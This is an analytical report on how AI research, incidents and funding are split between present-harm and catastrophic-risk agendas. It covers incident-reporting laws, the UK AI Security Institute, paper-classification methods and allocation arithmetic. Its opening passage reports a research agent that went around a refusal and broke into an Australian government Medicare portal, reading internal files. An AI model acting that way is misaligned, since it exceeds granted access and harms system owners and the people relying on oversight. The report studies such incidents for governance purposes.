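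News of the break-in was slow to reach the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email.

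The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and asked staff to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. The investigators were also to find out why the government's own systems had missed the break-in. These steps mostly concern government website security, and the published part of OpenAI's email mostly describes the weakness in the server. A researcher studying loss of control would also want the agent's instructions, its tools and a record of its reasoning before it went around the refusal. OpenAI offered supporting evidence, but whether that evidence helps both agendas depends on what someone asks for.

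Under the EU definition, the event would probably not count even if it had happened in an EU country after the reporting duty began. The agent was not a high-risk system on the market, nobody was hurt, and the portal suffered no serious and irreversible disruption. If the agent had read patients' records, its access might have breached EU law on personal data and therefore fundamental rights. Whether the event counted would then depend on which files were on the server, even though the agent's behaviour would have been the same.

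The separate duty for general-purpose models probably wouldn't cover the event either. The AI Act's definition of such a model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market, which may describe OpenAI's agent. If the underlying model was already on the market, the exclusion wouldn't apply, but the duty would still cover the event only if it led to one of the listed outcomes.

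The event comes closer to the California definition. It resembles the law's description of a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it caused nothing like 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The clause on loss of control requires death or injury. The remaining clause, on deception, doesn't require harm, and its exception for tests wouldn't protect OpenAI, because an evaluation of research skills is not designed to provoke deception. But the controls the agent got around were Australia's, and the published accounts don't report that it deceived OpenAI or interfered with the company's monitoring. On those facts, the event was probably not a critical safety incident.

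If it had been one, the 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. California might still learn something about such events because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are confidential, and the law does not require them to describe a particular break-in.

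The broad definitions cover the event most clearly. It was at least a hazard in the OECD's sense, because the same behaviour on a more sensitive server could plausibly have caused serious harm. It was a near miss even if reading internal files harmed no one. But a voluntary database can't compel anybody to report, and much of its content comes from the news. The public heard about this event in late September, more than three months after it happened. The laws can compel a company to report, but neither law's definition clearly covers the event.

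### What governance capacity consists of

Australia handled the break-in with people it already had, including security analysts, testers who try to break into the government's own systems, and its signals intelligence agency. The ability of public bodies to understand and control AI, often called governance capacity, consists of staff, test facilities, audit rules and legal powers.

Several kinds of organisation build governance capacity. Regulators receive reports, investigate and order changes. Standards bodies write technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply with the law. Certification bodies test and inspect products against those requirements. Government institutes test new models and develop better ways of testing them.

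Most of this governance capacity can serve either agenda because the work is similar. An inspector who can check whether a company's bias test measured what the company claims can learn to check a test of bioweapons capabilities the same way, although she may need a biologist's help. A secure room where outsiders can examine a model without copying it is equally useful for both. Rules on how auditors get access and who pays them also serve both, since a company can influence an audit of discrimination as easily as one of dangerous capabilities.

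Legal powers transfer between the two agendas less easily than skills do. SB 53 gives California's emergency office a way to receive reports about catastrophic risk but no role in discrimination cases, so its officials could have the skills to investigate a biased model and still lack the authority. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and developers it covers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

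Governance capacity is only partly dual-purpose. A government that trains 50 inspectors can move them between agendas fairly easily, but it may need new legislation to give them the powers they need for the new work.

### The UK institute after its change of name

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone judging by the new name and the announcement might conclude that the institute had dropped present-harm work.

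The UK AI Security Institute's own account of its work is more mixed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards against misuse, and loss of control, as one would expect from a catastrophic-risk institute. In simplified tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, for instance, the best success rate rose from below 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The institute still describes itself as "dedicated to AI safety and security research".

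It also kept a programme on societal impacts, with three parts:

- **Persuasion and political information.** The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and compared AI with internet search in an experiment. Both increased belief in accurate political information to almost the same extent.
- **Emotional dependence.** In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so daily. The institute also looked at posts in an online forum about AI companions, where users described symptoms of withdrawal when the service was down.
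- **Critical infrastructure.** Researchers classified over 1,000 tools that connect AI agents to financial services, using data up to July 2025. New tools increasingly let agents act, for example by transferring assets, instead of only reading data.

The work on infrastructure is more clearly dual-purpose than the work on emotional dependence, which is mostly about harm to users now. An agent that can move money might lose one customer's savings today, and could do much greater damage if many institutions relied on such agents.

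Discrimination is not one of the three parts. The institute says it looks at societal impacts closely tied to what models can do and leaves aside more diffuse economic and environmental effects. This is weak evidence by itself, because the publication covers only some of the institute's work, but it is consistent with the government's announcement. The institute therefore seems to have kept some present-harm work but dropped, or never prioritized, the kind that present-harm researchers publish most.

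The institute can use some of the same skills in both areas. It runs randomised trials of whether talking to AI makes people emotionally dependent, and studies of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology. In one of the biology studies, non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who used only the internet. Both kinds of study require staff who can recruit volunteers, design a comparison and measure the effect on people. A study that assigned the institute's whole budget to one area would hide this overlap.

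### How paper counts divide governance research

People who classify papers also have to divide governance work between the two agendas. Silva and Oduro classified far more of it as ethics than as safety for 2020 to 2025.

| Class | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Audit methods, tools and access | 111 |
| Ethics | Algorithmic and bias audits | 67 |
| Ethics | Regulation and standards | 140 |
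| Ethics | Public-sector AI | 25 |
| Ethics | Anti-discrimination and rights law | 18 |
| Safety | Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 |
| Safety | Policy and governance | 21 |
| Safety | Strategy and forecasting | 6 |
| Safety | AI welfare | 1 |

Ethics has 178 papers on auditing and 183 on governance and law. Safety has 13 on auditing and 28 on technical governance and policy. The totals are 361 and 41, a ratio of almost nine to one.

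Part of the difference comes from the coding procedure. The language model first assigned each paper to a class, then chose a subdomain from that class's list. If two papers proposed the same rules for giving outside auditors access to a company's model, but one abstract gave discrimination as the reason and the other gave loss of control, the first paper would probably go to "audit methods, tools and access" in ethics and the second to "auditing and third-party evaluation" in safety. When choosing a subdomain, the language model could note that a different class would fit better, but Silva and Oduro recorded these notes without moving the paper.

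The choice of conferences also contributes to the difference. Governance papers are common at the three ethics conferences but rare at the machine-learning conferences. Silva and Oduro left out journals, preprints, industry reports and publications like the UK institute's, where much of the governance work on catastrophic risk appears. Some of the difference is probably real, since auditing grew up largely around documented cases of discrimination. Silva and Oduro found audits among the methods or evidence of 4.9% of ethics papers and only 0.4% of safety papers.

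If all 361 ethics papers on governance counted as safety papers instead, the gap between ethics and safety would narrow, but ethics would still lead over the six years, by 3,865 papers to 2,543.

Safety had 69 more papers than ethics in 2025, a lead that would disappear if a coder moved 35 papers from safety to ethics. Across all six years, 41 safety papers are on governance. About 59% of all safety papers date from 2025, which suggests that roughly 24 of the governance papers do too. Moving those 24 to ethics would leave safety ahead by about 21 papers.

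A coder could also move governance papers from both classes into a shared category. If governance made up the same proportion of each class in 2025 as over the whole period, this would remove about 104 papers from ethics and 24 from safety, and safety's lead in 2025 would grow from 69 to about 149. The proportion for safety is less certain, because the mix of safety research changed a great deal over those years, while the mix of ethics research stayed fairly stable.

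## What classifiers look at: subject, motive, sponsor or wording

To classify a dual-purpose paper as either present-harm or catastrophic-risk work, researchers have used its technical subject, the authors' motive, the sponsor or employer, the wording, and the place of publication. These criteria can lead to different labels for the same paper.

Suppose a university group finds that a language model gives worse answers to people who write in one dialect of English. The researchers compare the model's activations on the same questions in the dialect and in standard English, and they find an internal pattern that links the dialect with poor education. Their abstract describes this method and the harm to dialect speakers. A foundation that wants to prevent AI catastrophes funds the work because it hopes that better tools for analysing models will help to detect deception. The group publishes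 at a conference on language processing.

| Ground | What the coder needs | Label for the dialect paper |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, judged by method | Title and abstract | Catastrophic-risk, if the rule puts analysis of models' internals there |
| Subject, judged by problem | Title and abstract | Present-harm |
| Stated motive | Abstract or introduction | Present-harm |
| Sponsor | Acknowledgments and a list of funders | Catastrophic-risk |
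| Employer | Authors' affiliations | Neither |
| Wording | Searchable text and a list of terms | Either, depending on the terms |
| Place of publication | Name of the conference | Neither |

Nobody has to misread the paper to get any of these labels.

### Technical subject

Sorting by subject is practical because a title and abstract usually show what a paper is about. But a paper's subject includes both a method and a problem. The dialect paper's method is interpretability and its problem is bias. Silva and Oduro's rule gives priority to the problem, so they would probably label the paper as ethics. Giving priority to the method would make it a safety paper.

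CSET, the Georgetown research centre behind ETO, made an early attempt to map safety research by subject. Its 2022 study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of scientific literature that groups publications by how they cite one another. The researchers looked for groups that dealt with robustness, interpretability or reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of being given a fixed one. They took "AI safety" to mean mainly technical research, rather than legal, political or social research, and did not claim that the three areas covered all of it.

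CSET has no separate category for bias, so the dialect paper might count as safety if it mostly cited interpretability research, and fall outside the study if it mostly cited research on language and discrimination. A label assigned to a whole group of publications will also be wrong for some of them.

CSET adapted the three areas from a scheme by DeepMind's safety researchers and from example topics for a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of catastrophic-risk work. A classification by subject can therefore reflect the priorities of a company or a sponsor.

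ETO uses a much wider definition. It counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making sure that AI systems work as intended, with minimal harmful side effects, in real conditions. Research on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and monitoring and control usually qualifies. Most research on privacy-preserving machine learning does not, and neither do arguments about what fairness is. Policy research is less likely to qualify even if it discusses AI safety, because ETO considers it mostly about the incentives of the people who build and deploy systems.

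The definition covers fairness because ETO assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that designers do not intend their systems to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates by race has therefore failed to perform its intended function, as has a self-driving car that kills someone. Research on a surveillance system that works exactly as its owner wants would be harder to fit under the definition.

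ETO also requires a side effect to follow directly from what a deployed system does. This excludes an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government, and probably a study of data labellers' working conditions. The definition is therefore broad for technical work but narrow for work on institutions, and it leaves out parts of both the present-harm and catastrophic-risk agendas.

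The dialect paper would easily qualify for the label because it concerns both explainability and bias, but the label wouldn't place it in either the present-harm or the catastrophic-risk category.

#### How ETO applies the definition

ETO's *Documentation* describes how the team turned the definition into a classifier. Staff collected articles that might be about AI safety, read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of them, and labeled each one as relevant or not. Other researchers at CSET independently labeled 256 of the same articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

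The team then wrote 83 "labelling functions", simple rules that each give a provisional verdict on an article. Sixty-nine look for particular words or patterns in the title or abstract, or check the place or year of publication. The other 14 use groups of articles with similar titles and abstracts. ETO applied the functions to the marked articles and to 15,000 unmarked ones, combined the verdicts into provisional labels, and trained a statistical model on those labels. The team tested the model against articles that staff had marked by hand, then ran it on the English-language AI articles in a very large collection of scholarly work.

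ETO therefore defines safety research by subject but identifies it largely by wording, and partly by place and date of publication. This lets it sort far more articles than people could read, but it also causes errors when those features don't match an article's subject. In the test, about 27% of the articles the model flagged were not about safety, according to staff. The model also depends on text that may be missing. Only 41% of the articles in the whole collection have an English abstract, although the share is probably higher for AI articles.

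#### ETO's share of AI research and how people use it

In ETO's latest published figures, safety articles make up about 2% of AI research, or about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. The share was the same in the 2017 to 2022 edition, which counted about 30,000 safety articles, because AI research as a whole was also growing quickly.

ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019 to 2024, and the new figures allow a rough estimate. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation and gives this as 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine at roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. The safety share is then

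56,000 / 2,000,000 = 2.8%

The inputs are rounded, so the figure could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 3.3%. ETO also improved its data between the two editions, so part of the apparent rise from 2% may come from those changes.

People who warn about extreme risks use similar figures. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are on safety. ETO's figures fall within or close to this range. They give the estimate while arguing that humanity is not on track to handle large-scale risks, and do not define safety there. If the range comes from broad counts like ETO's, it also includes present-harm work and overstates the share that deals with extreme risks.

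The broad figure is still appropriate in its context, because the preceding sentence contrasts the resources that go into making AI more powerful with those that go into safety and reducing harm. Bengio and colleagues also include methods for reducing bias among the research they want companies and governments to fund, and they reject the idea that people must choose between present and emerging risks.

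*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes a similar argument about a different set of papers. It reports that about 2% of papers at top machine-learning venues are "safety-relevant" and concludes that few researchers are working to make AI safer. It also says that most of the other 98% focus on building more powerful systems more quickly. The 2% figure can't support that claim, because a paper outside the safety category may be about medicine, theory or fairness. ETO estimates that a tenth of AI research concerns medicine. That estimate covers a wider set of publications, but it illustrates how much work belongs to neither group.

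### Motive

A coder who sorts by motive asks why the authors did the research. The best evidence would be their plans or the proposal they sent to a funder, but a coder normally has only the reasons given in the paper, which authors choose partly for their audience. Critch and Krueger noticed a habit of explaining work on large risks through smaller ones, so counts by stated motive are likely to miss some catastrophic-risk work. In the dialect paper, the stated motive is fairness to the people who use the model, and the foundation's interest in deception may not appear at all.

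*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* uses motive as one criterion for including research. Its two compilers wanted to help donors assess organisations that work on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society profoundly. They included research "motivated by, and substantively informing" the problem of making such AI safe. They aimed for near-complete coverage of formal research by safety organisations from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items, and added about 570 others.

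A machine-learning researcher objected in the comments that the list favoured certain organisations. It included one paper on robustness by Dan Hendrycks but left out another he had published the same year, which had four times as many citations. The researcher said the main difference was that the first paper had co-authors at DeepMind. The researcher thought a focus on motive might have caused the bias, because people who can't observe a motive will infer it from the organisation's reputation.

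One of the compilers replied that the bias was toward safety organisations rather than large ones, because the compilers had found papers mostly by writing to those organisations and by following references in review articles. The compiler also thought Hendrycks's papers were borderline at best, since people would probably have done the work even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. The compiler added the papers the objector had named, but expected a later review to remove them as "too near-term-motivated". When the objector pointed out that about half of the DeepMind papers on the list would fail the same test, the compiler agreed and said most of those should go too.

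The two also disagreed about research on verification, which means mathematically proving that a neural network will stay within certain limits. The objector asked why a verification paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its concern about catastrophe, would probably get onto the list when more influential academic papers on the subject would not. The compiler conceded that MIRI's paper would probably discuss transformative AI openly, which would make the connection easier for a non-expert to see, or might make it look stronger than it was. Faced with such an inconsistency, the compiler preferred to leave out both kinds of paper.

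#### Should motive count at all?

Some people in the field argue that coders should judge technical content rather than motive. Research by people who never think about catastrophe is sometimes more relevant to preventing it than research by people who do. Motives are also hard to find out. In one online discussion of academic work on AI safety, a reader who had spent about two hours on researchers' papers and websites said the work was quite easy to summarise but the motives were hard to work out.

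Motive may still matter because it can affect how useful the work turns out to be. The compiler of the database used "motivated" to mean that someone had chosen the topic because it was unusually likely to lead to results on transformative AI, whatever the researchers' personal reasons. Two groups could write the same dialect paper and do different work next. A group concerned about deception would probably test whether a model can hide what it has inferred about a user, while a group concerned about dialect speakers would be more likely to close the gap in the answers and check the result with real users.

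This is a good reason for a donor to care about motive, because a donor is funding future work. It is a weaker reason to classify a finished paper by motive, since other people can use the results for their own purposes. The compiler's question of whether the work would have happened anyway is also more useful to a donor than to someone who wants to know how much work exists. The objector thought the question was good but had little to do with motive, and considered it unreasonable to exclude a paper because someone else would have written a similar one within three years.

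The choice also depends on which argument the count is meant to support. The argument that catastrophic-risk work draws people and money away from present harms is about what researchers and funders are trying to do, so motive or sponsor is relevant. Whether a risk is neglected depends on how much useful work exists, regardless of who did it or why, so it is better to classify by content, which will usually produce a higher count.

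### Sponsor and employer

Sponsors are easier to check than motives, because papers print the authors' affiliations and usually thank their funders. The AI Safety Research Tracker (2026), the source of the 8.3% safety share at three machine-learning conferences, used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at those conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them as safety papers. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, so the treatment of that one dual-purpose area affects 28% of the safety papers.

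The makers then searched the first pages and acknowledgments of the safety papers for names on their list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked each match to separate affiliations and thanks from passing mentions, and chose the organisation that had probably led the work.

Classifying by subject produced 999 safety papers for 2026. The makers could retrieve the full text of 954 and found a verified link to a listed organisation or funder in 150 of those, or about 16%. The count by subject is therefore more than six times as large as a count that also requires a link to a sponsor.

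The makers call their figures for sponsors a lower bound, because their list is incomplete and the search can miss a credit late in a paper. The count is also low because they looked for sponsors only among papers that the language model had already classified as safety. If the dialect paper had appeared at one of the three conferences, the model would probably have classified it as ethics and fairness, and nobody would have checked who paid for it. The 150 papers qualify by both subject and sponsor, so they don't include all the papers that safety funders paid for.

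In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers had a verified link, and the makers conclude that most of the field's growth has come from researchers outside the established safety organisations. The numbers are consistent with this, but nine papers is a very small base. The list may also have missed more organisations as the field grew, which would make the share appear to fall more steeply than it did.

Counts by sponsor depend heavily on a few choices. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers across all years, while the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. About 600 papers have any verified link, so a coder who decided that an Open Philanthropy grant was poor evidence of a paper's purpose could change the labels of up to a fifth of them. Counts also depend on whether an organisation is credited only for papers it led or for every paper with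 at least one author there. For Google DeepMind, the first method gives 42 papers and the second gives 107.

A sponsor's reasons for funding work may differ from the researchers' reasons for doing it, and a group may have several sponsors with different aims. Sorting by sponsor is therefore likely to classify some work by the funder's cause even when the researchers see it differently. The list of organisations also covers only one side, so comparing the two agendas by sponsor would require an equally thorough list of organisations that pay for present-harm work, and a decision on how to classify government research councils that fund both.

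#### Company research

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, considered both employer and subject. They looked at what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were publishing on "safe AI development", which they defined as building systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. A paper counted as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They found 80 relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the category that fitted best.

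The largest category was the use of human feedback to train models, with 31 papers, followed by interpretability, with 19. Delaney and colleagues note that training with human feedback also stops chatbots from giving offensive replies and makes them more useful to customers, and that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. A count of company papers on preventing large-scale risks therefore includes a good deal of work that also has more immediate uses.

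Classifying papers by employer can give inconsistent results when companies reorganise. Google had two AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, until it merged them in April 2023. Of the two, Delaney and colleagues included only DeepMind before the merger, and they included the merged group afterwards. If a Google Brain team had published similar safety papers in March and May 2023, only the second would have been eligible.

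The dialect paper would not be eligible, because its authors work at a university. If its first author had also listed Anthropic as an affiliation, it could have been considered, and the researchers would then have had to decide whether a paper on dialect bias was relevant to large-scale risk.

Company papers are also an incomplete record of company research. Delaney and colleagues point out that firms may withhold results that would help competitors or help people get around safeguards, and that some staff may not want to write a paper. They think this affects some subjects more than others, because interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some research on attacks is safer to keep private. A count of published papers may therefore exaggerate interpretability's share of company research.

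### Wording

Keyword searches need no judgment about each paper, so researchers can apply them to a whole index of the literature. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, did this for papers from 1985 to 2019. They divided the field into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy, and wrote search queries for eleven topics, including robustness, interpretability, value alignment, fairness and privacy. They arranged the technical topics using the same DeepMind scheme as CSET but placed fairness and privacy within it, so their definition was wider than CSET's and, on privacy, wider than ETO's.

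They adjusted the queries on the Scopus index until about 90% of the results in their samples were relevant, then ran the same queries on two other databases. The 90% figure indicates how many irrelevant papers the queries returned on Scopus, but not how many relevant papers they missed, and it may not hold for the other databases. Topics without a good query, such as verifiability, were left out of the search.

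The keywords on the results suggest that the queries also reached well beyond what most people would call safety research. The most common keywords included "fuzzy systems" (929 papers) and "genetic algorithms" (738). Many of these papers may be about ordinary prediction tools that happen to be easy to interpret. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their queries may have caused over- or underestimates and that they did not read all the papers.

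Words also have different meanings in different fields. In language processing, "alignment" can mean matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation, so a search for that word would return papers unrelated to human values. Authors can also change a paper's classification by rewording it, without changing the research. A search for present-harm terms will find the dialect paper if its abstract uses "bias" and "disparity", but a search for safety terms may find it instead if the abstract describes a study of the model's "robustness to dialect".

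One solution is to search by words and then have a person judge the content. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge does this for its bibliography, with separate rules for finding publications and for judging their relevance. A publication doesn't need to contain the phrase "existential risk" to qualify, but it must be about a global and catastrophic risk, which CSER defines as one that causes at least about 10 million deaths. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If one coder used CSER's definition and another used California's, they could classify a paper on AI and terrorism differently even if they agreed about its content.

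### Place of publication

The place of publication is the easiest thing to record, and it often determines whether a paper is counted. The dialect paper would be missing from the AI Safety Research Tracker, which covers only three machine-learning conferences, but it might be in Silva and Oduro's study, which includes conferences on language processing. A coder who labeled papers at ethics conferences as ethics and papers at safety workshops as safety would have no label for the dialect paper.

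Comparisons between organisations have the same problem if the organisations publish in different ways. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the safety share of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind from titles alone. It used a language model to assign each title probabilities of being about safety, capabilities or something else, covering 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. It warns readers to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two, because adding a paper to an index isn't the same as putting a post on a company's front page. Companies choose front-page posts partly for publicity, so DeepMind's index is probably a better guide to how its researchers spend their time.

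The choice of publications can also reverse a trend. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* showed an apparent fall in technical research on the safety of transformative AI in 2020. The size of the fall depended on which organisations the compilers included, and adding blog posts turned it into a rise.

| Technical safety items included | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
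| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With blog posts included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The rise may not be the more accurate result. A blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and the compilers describe their selection of posts as very haphazard. They had probably also missed some formal papers from 2020, because organisations take time to report new work and review articles take time to cite it. They offered several possible explanations for the fall, including the pandemic, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data until someone could explain the fall.

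## Ways of allocating mixed work, and what each does to the totals

Coders who agree that a paper serves both agendas still have to decide how to count it. They can give it one label, count it on both sides, divide it between the sides, put it in a separate category, or leave it out.

The choice of allocation method can change the totals substantially. Suppose someone sorts 250 papers and finds that 60 clearly concern catastrophic risk, 90 clearly concern present harm and 100 are dual-purpose.

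| Treatment of the 100 dual-purpose papers | Catastrophic-risk total | Present-harm total | Which side leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60 | 90 | Present-harm by 30 |
| Put them in a third category | 60 | 90 | Present-harm by 30, with 100 shared |
| Count them on both sides | 160 | 190 | Present-harm by 30 |
| Give half of each paper to each side | 110 | 140 | Present-harm by 30 |
| Divide them 40:60, like the clear papers | 100 | 150 | Present-harm by 50 |
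| Give them all to catastrophic risk | 160 | 90 | Catastrophic-risk by 70 |
| Give them all to present harm | 60 | 190 | Present-harm by 130 |

### What each option assumes

Under single-label coding, each paper goes into one category, usually the one that matches its main focus. The totals add up to 250, so the percentages are easy to read. Anyone who uses this method assumes that every paper has one main purpose that a coder can identify. If a paper has two equal purposes, its label depends on how the coding rule breaks ties. In the example, catastrophic-risk work leads only if coders give it at least 66 of the 100 dual-purpose papers. Coders who tossed a coin for each paper would reach 66 about once in 1,000 attempts. Coders who labeled papers by method could easily reach it, because they would put most of the doubtful papers in the same category.

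Multi-label coding counts a dual-purpose paper once for each side, which treats it as worth as much to each side as a paper that serves only that side. This suits questions about the supply of useful research, since an auditor can use a result against discrimination without making it less useful to someone worried about deception. It is less suitable for budgets, because each dollar can be spent only once. The two totals add up to 350 for only 250 papers, with catastrophic-risk work making up 64% of the papers and present-harm work 76%. Dividing by 350 instead gives 46% and 54%, which makes the two sides look closer than they are among the clear papers, where the split is 40% to 60%.

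Fractional coding splits each dual-purpose paper between the two categories by a stated share. The totals then add up to the number of papers, but the coder has to justify the share, and papers rarely contain evidence for one. Even a half-and-half split assumes that the work helps both sides equally. Splitting the papers in the same proportion as the clearly classified ones assumes that dual-purpose work leans the way the rest of the field does, and it gives the same percentages as leaving the dual-purpose papers out.

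With a third category for shared work, the coder doesn't have to guess which side a dual-purpose paper belongs to, and decides only whether it serves both. Coders may still disagree about how strong the second purpose has to be. If a more generous coder moved 20 of the 90 present-harm papers into the shared category, present-harm work would lead catastrophic-risk work by 10 papers instead of 30.

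Totals that leave out dual-purpose papers measure how much research serves only one agenda. This is reasonable to measure, but here it excludes 40% of the papers. Readers will probably take the totals for the whole field unless they are told how many papers were excluded.

Leaving out the dual-purpose papers, counting each one once on both sides, and splitting each one equally between the sides all preserve the 30-paper lead, because each method adds the same amount to both totals. The side with more clear papers stays ahead however much dual-purpose work there is, so agreement among the three methods doesn't test whether the result is robust.

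### The break-even share

Let C be the amount of clearly catastrophic-risk work, P the amount of clearly present-harm work and D the amount of dual-purpose work. If a coder credits a share a of the dual-purpose work to catastrophic risk and the rest to present harm, the totals are

catastrophic-risk = C + aD

present-harm = P + (1 − a)D

Catastrophic-risk work leads when C + aD > P + (1 − a)D. Rearranged, this is

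a > 1/2 + (P − C)/(2D)

The right-hand side is the break-even share, at which the two totals are equal. In the example it is 1/2 + 30/200 = 0.65, which gives each category 125 papers. Someone who gives catastrophic-risk work 60% of the credit for the dual-purpose papers should conclude that present-harm work leads, and someone who gives it 70% should conclude the opposite.

The break-even share moves closer to one half as the number of dual-purpose papers grows relative to the gap between the two counts of clear papers. With 1,000 dual-purpose papers instead of 100, it would be 0.515, and a very small disagreement about the share could change which side leads. With only 20, it would be 1.25, and because no share can be larger than 1, present-harm work would lead however the coder divided the papers. In general, the division cannot reverse the order if the gap between P and C is larger than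 D. This is quick to check and worth checking before arguing about the right share.

The formula assumes that the two sides' credits for a paper add up to one. A more general version also covers double counting. If catastrophic risk gets a share a of each dual-purpose paper and present harm gets a share b, catastrophic-risk work leads when

(a − b)D > P − C

In the example, adding the mixed papers reverses the order among the clear papers only if a exceeds b by more than 0.3. Counting every mixed paper in full on both sides makes a and b equal, so the order stays the same.

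When the items are grants, a has to be an average weighted by money. Suppose the figures in the example are millions of dollars, and the $100 million of dual-purpose funding consists of one $50 million grant that is 90% about catastrophic risk and fifty $1 million grants that are 45% about it. The unweighted average across the 51 grants is about 46%, which would put present harm ahead by about $38 million. The average weighted by money is 67.5%, which puts catastrophic risk ahead by $5 million.

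### Climate aid

Governments that give aid have a similar problem, because one project can serve several purposes. A well-managed forest can store carbon, protect people from the effects of a changing climate, shelter wildlife and improve the soil. The OECD's handbook for donors, *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), explains how they score each project against four objectives: limiting climate change (mitigation), adapting to it, protecting biodiversity and combating desertification. The scores are called Rio markers because the objectives come from conventions that began with the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.

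An objective scores 2 ("principal") if the donor would not have funded the project without it. It scores 1 ("significant") if the project's documents state it and the donor shaped the project partly to meet it, but funded the project mainly for other reasons. A score of 0 means someone checked and found that the project did not target the objective, and a blank means nobody checked. A project that only limits its own environmental damage will usually score 0.

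The scores depend on what donors intended, not on what the project achieved. A project to help clinics cope with diseases spread by water or insects counts as adaptation only if its documents give climate change as a reason, even though the clinics may get the same help either way. So the markers have the weaknesses of any classification by stated motive.

A project can score 2 on several objectives, and it counts at its full value under each. To get total climate aid, the OECD adds the adaptation and mitigation totals and subtracts the projects marked for both. The same calculation on the invented papers gives 160 + 190 − 100 = 250. For economic sectors, though, the OECD asks donors to divide a project among up to ten sectors, using percentages that must add up to 100.

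Unlike a single label, markers preserve the overlap between objectives and show how important each one was to the donor. But they don't determine how much of a project's money to count as climate money, a figure governments need when they report to the UN climate convention. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) shows how 30 donors calculated theirs for 2021 and 2022. Twenty mainly multiplied each project's value by a fixed percentage. When climate was the principal objective, all of these counted the full value except Switzerland, which used 85%. When climate was a significant objective, most used between 30% and 50%, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia used 100%. A $10 million project with climate as a significant objective would therefore usually count as $3 million if funded by Canada, $4 million by Norway, $5 million by Japan and $10 million by Poland.

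Donors also disagree about how to count projects for which both climate objectives are significant. Austria counts half of such a project, as it does when only one objective is significant, while Germany counts all of it.

Some donors estimate the share project by project, and their figures for significant projects are mostly lower than the fixed percentages. France's development agency most often arrived at 22% or 23%, while other French agencies used a fixed 40%. Finland's most common figures were 10% for mitigation and 20% for adaptation. The Netherlands normally uses 40%, but when it examined a few larger programmes individually, it arrived at figures between 1% and 27%. This suggests the usual fixed percentages are too high, though the evidence comes from only a few countries, and the Dutch may have picked programmes for which 40% already looked too high.

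The same choice could decide which kind of AI research has the larger total. Suppose coders marked catastrophic risk as the principal objective and present harm as a significant one for all 100 dual-purpose papers in the invented example. If a significant objective counted as 40% of a paper, catastrophic-risk work would lead by 160 to 130. At Poland's 100%, present-harm work would lead by 190 to 160. The order changes at 70%, and the markers give no basis for choosing a figure above or below that.

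Oxfam, the aid charity, deals with this uncertainty by publishing a range. It counts 30% of the value of significant projects in its low estimate of climate aid and 50% in its high estimate, and defends the range partly by pointing to the different percentages that governments use. This practice is worth copying because a range can settle a comparison even when nobody knows the exact share. If the share of dual-purpose work counted as catastrophic-risk work plausibly lay between 0.3 and 0.5, present-harm work would lead throughout, by 160 to 90 at 0.3 and by 140 to 110 at 0.5. A range from 0.5 to 0.8 would include the break-even share, so neither category would clearly lead.

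### Climate weights in the EU budget

The European Commission adapted the Rio markers to its own budget and gave each kind of spending a weight of 0%, 40% or 100%, according to its expected contribution to climate action. These weights make it easy to produce a total for a very large budget. The EU had committed to spending at least 20% of its 2014 to 2020 budget on climate action, and the Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion, or 20.1%.

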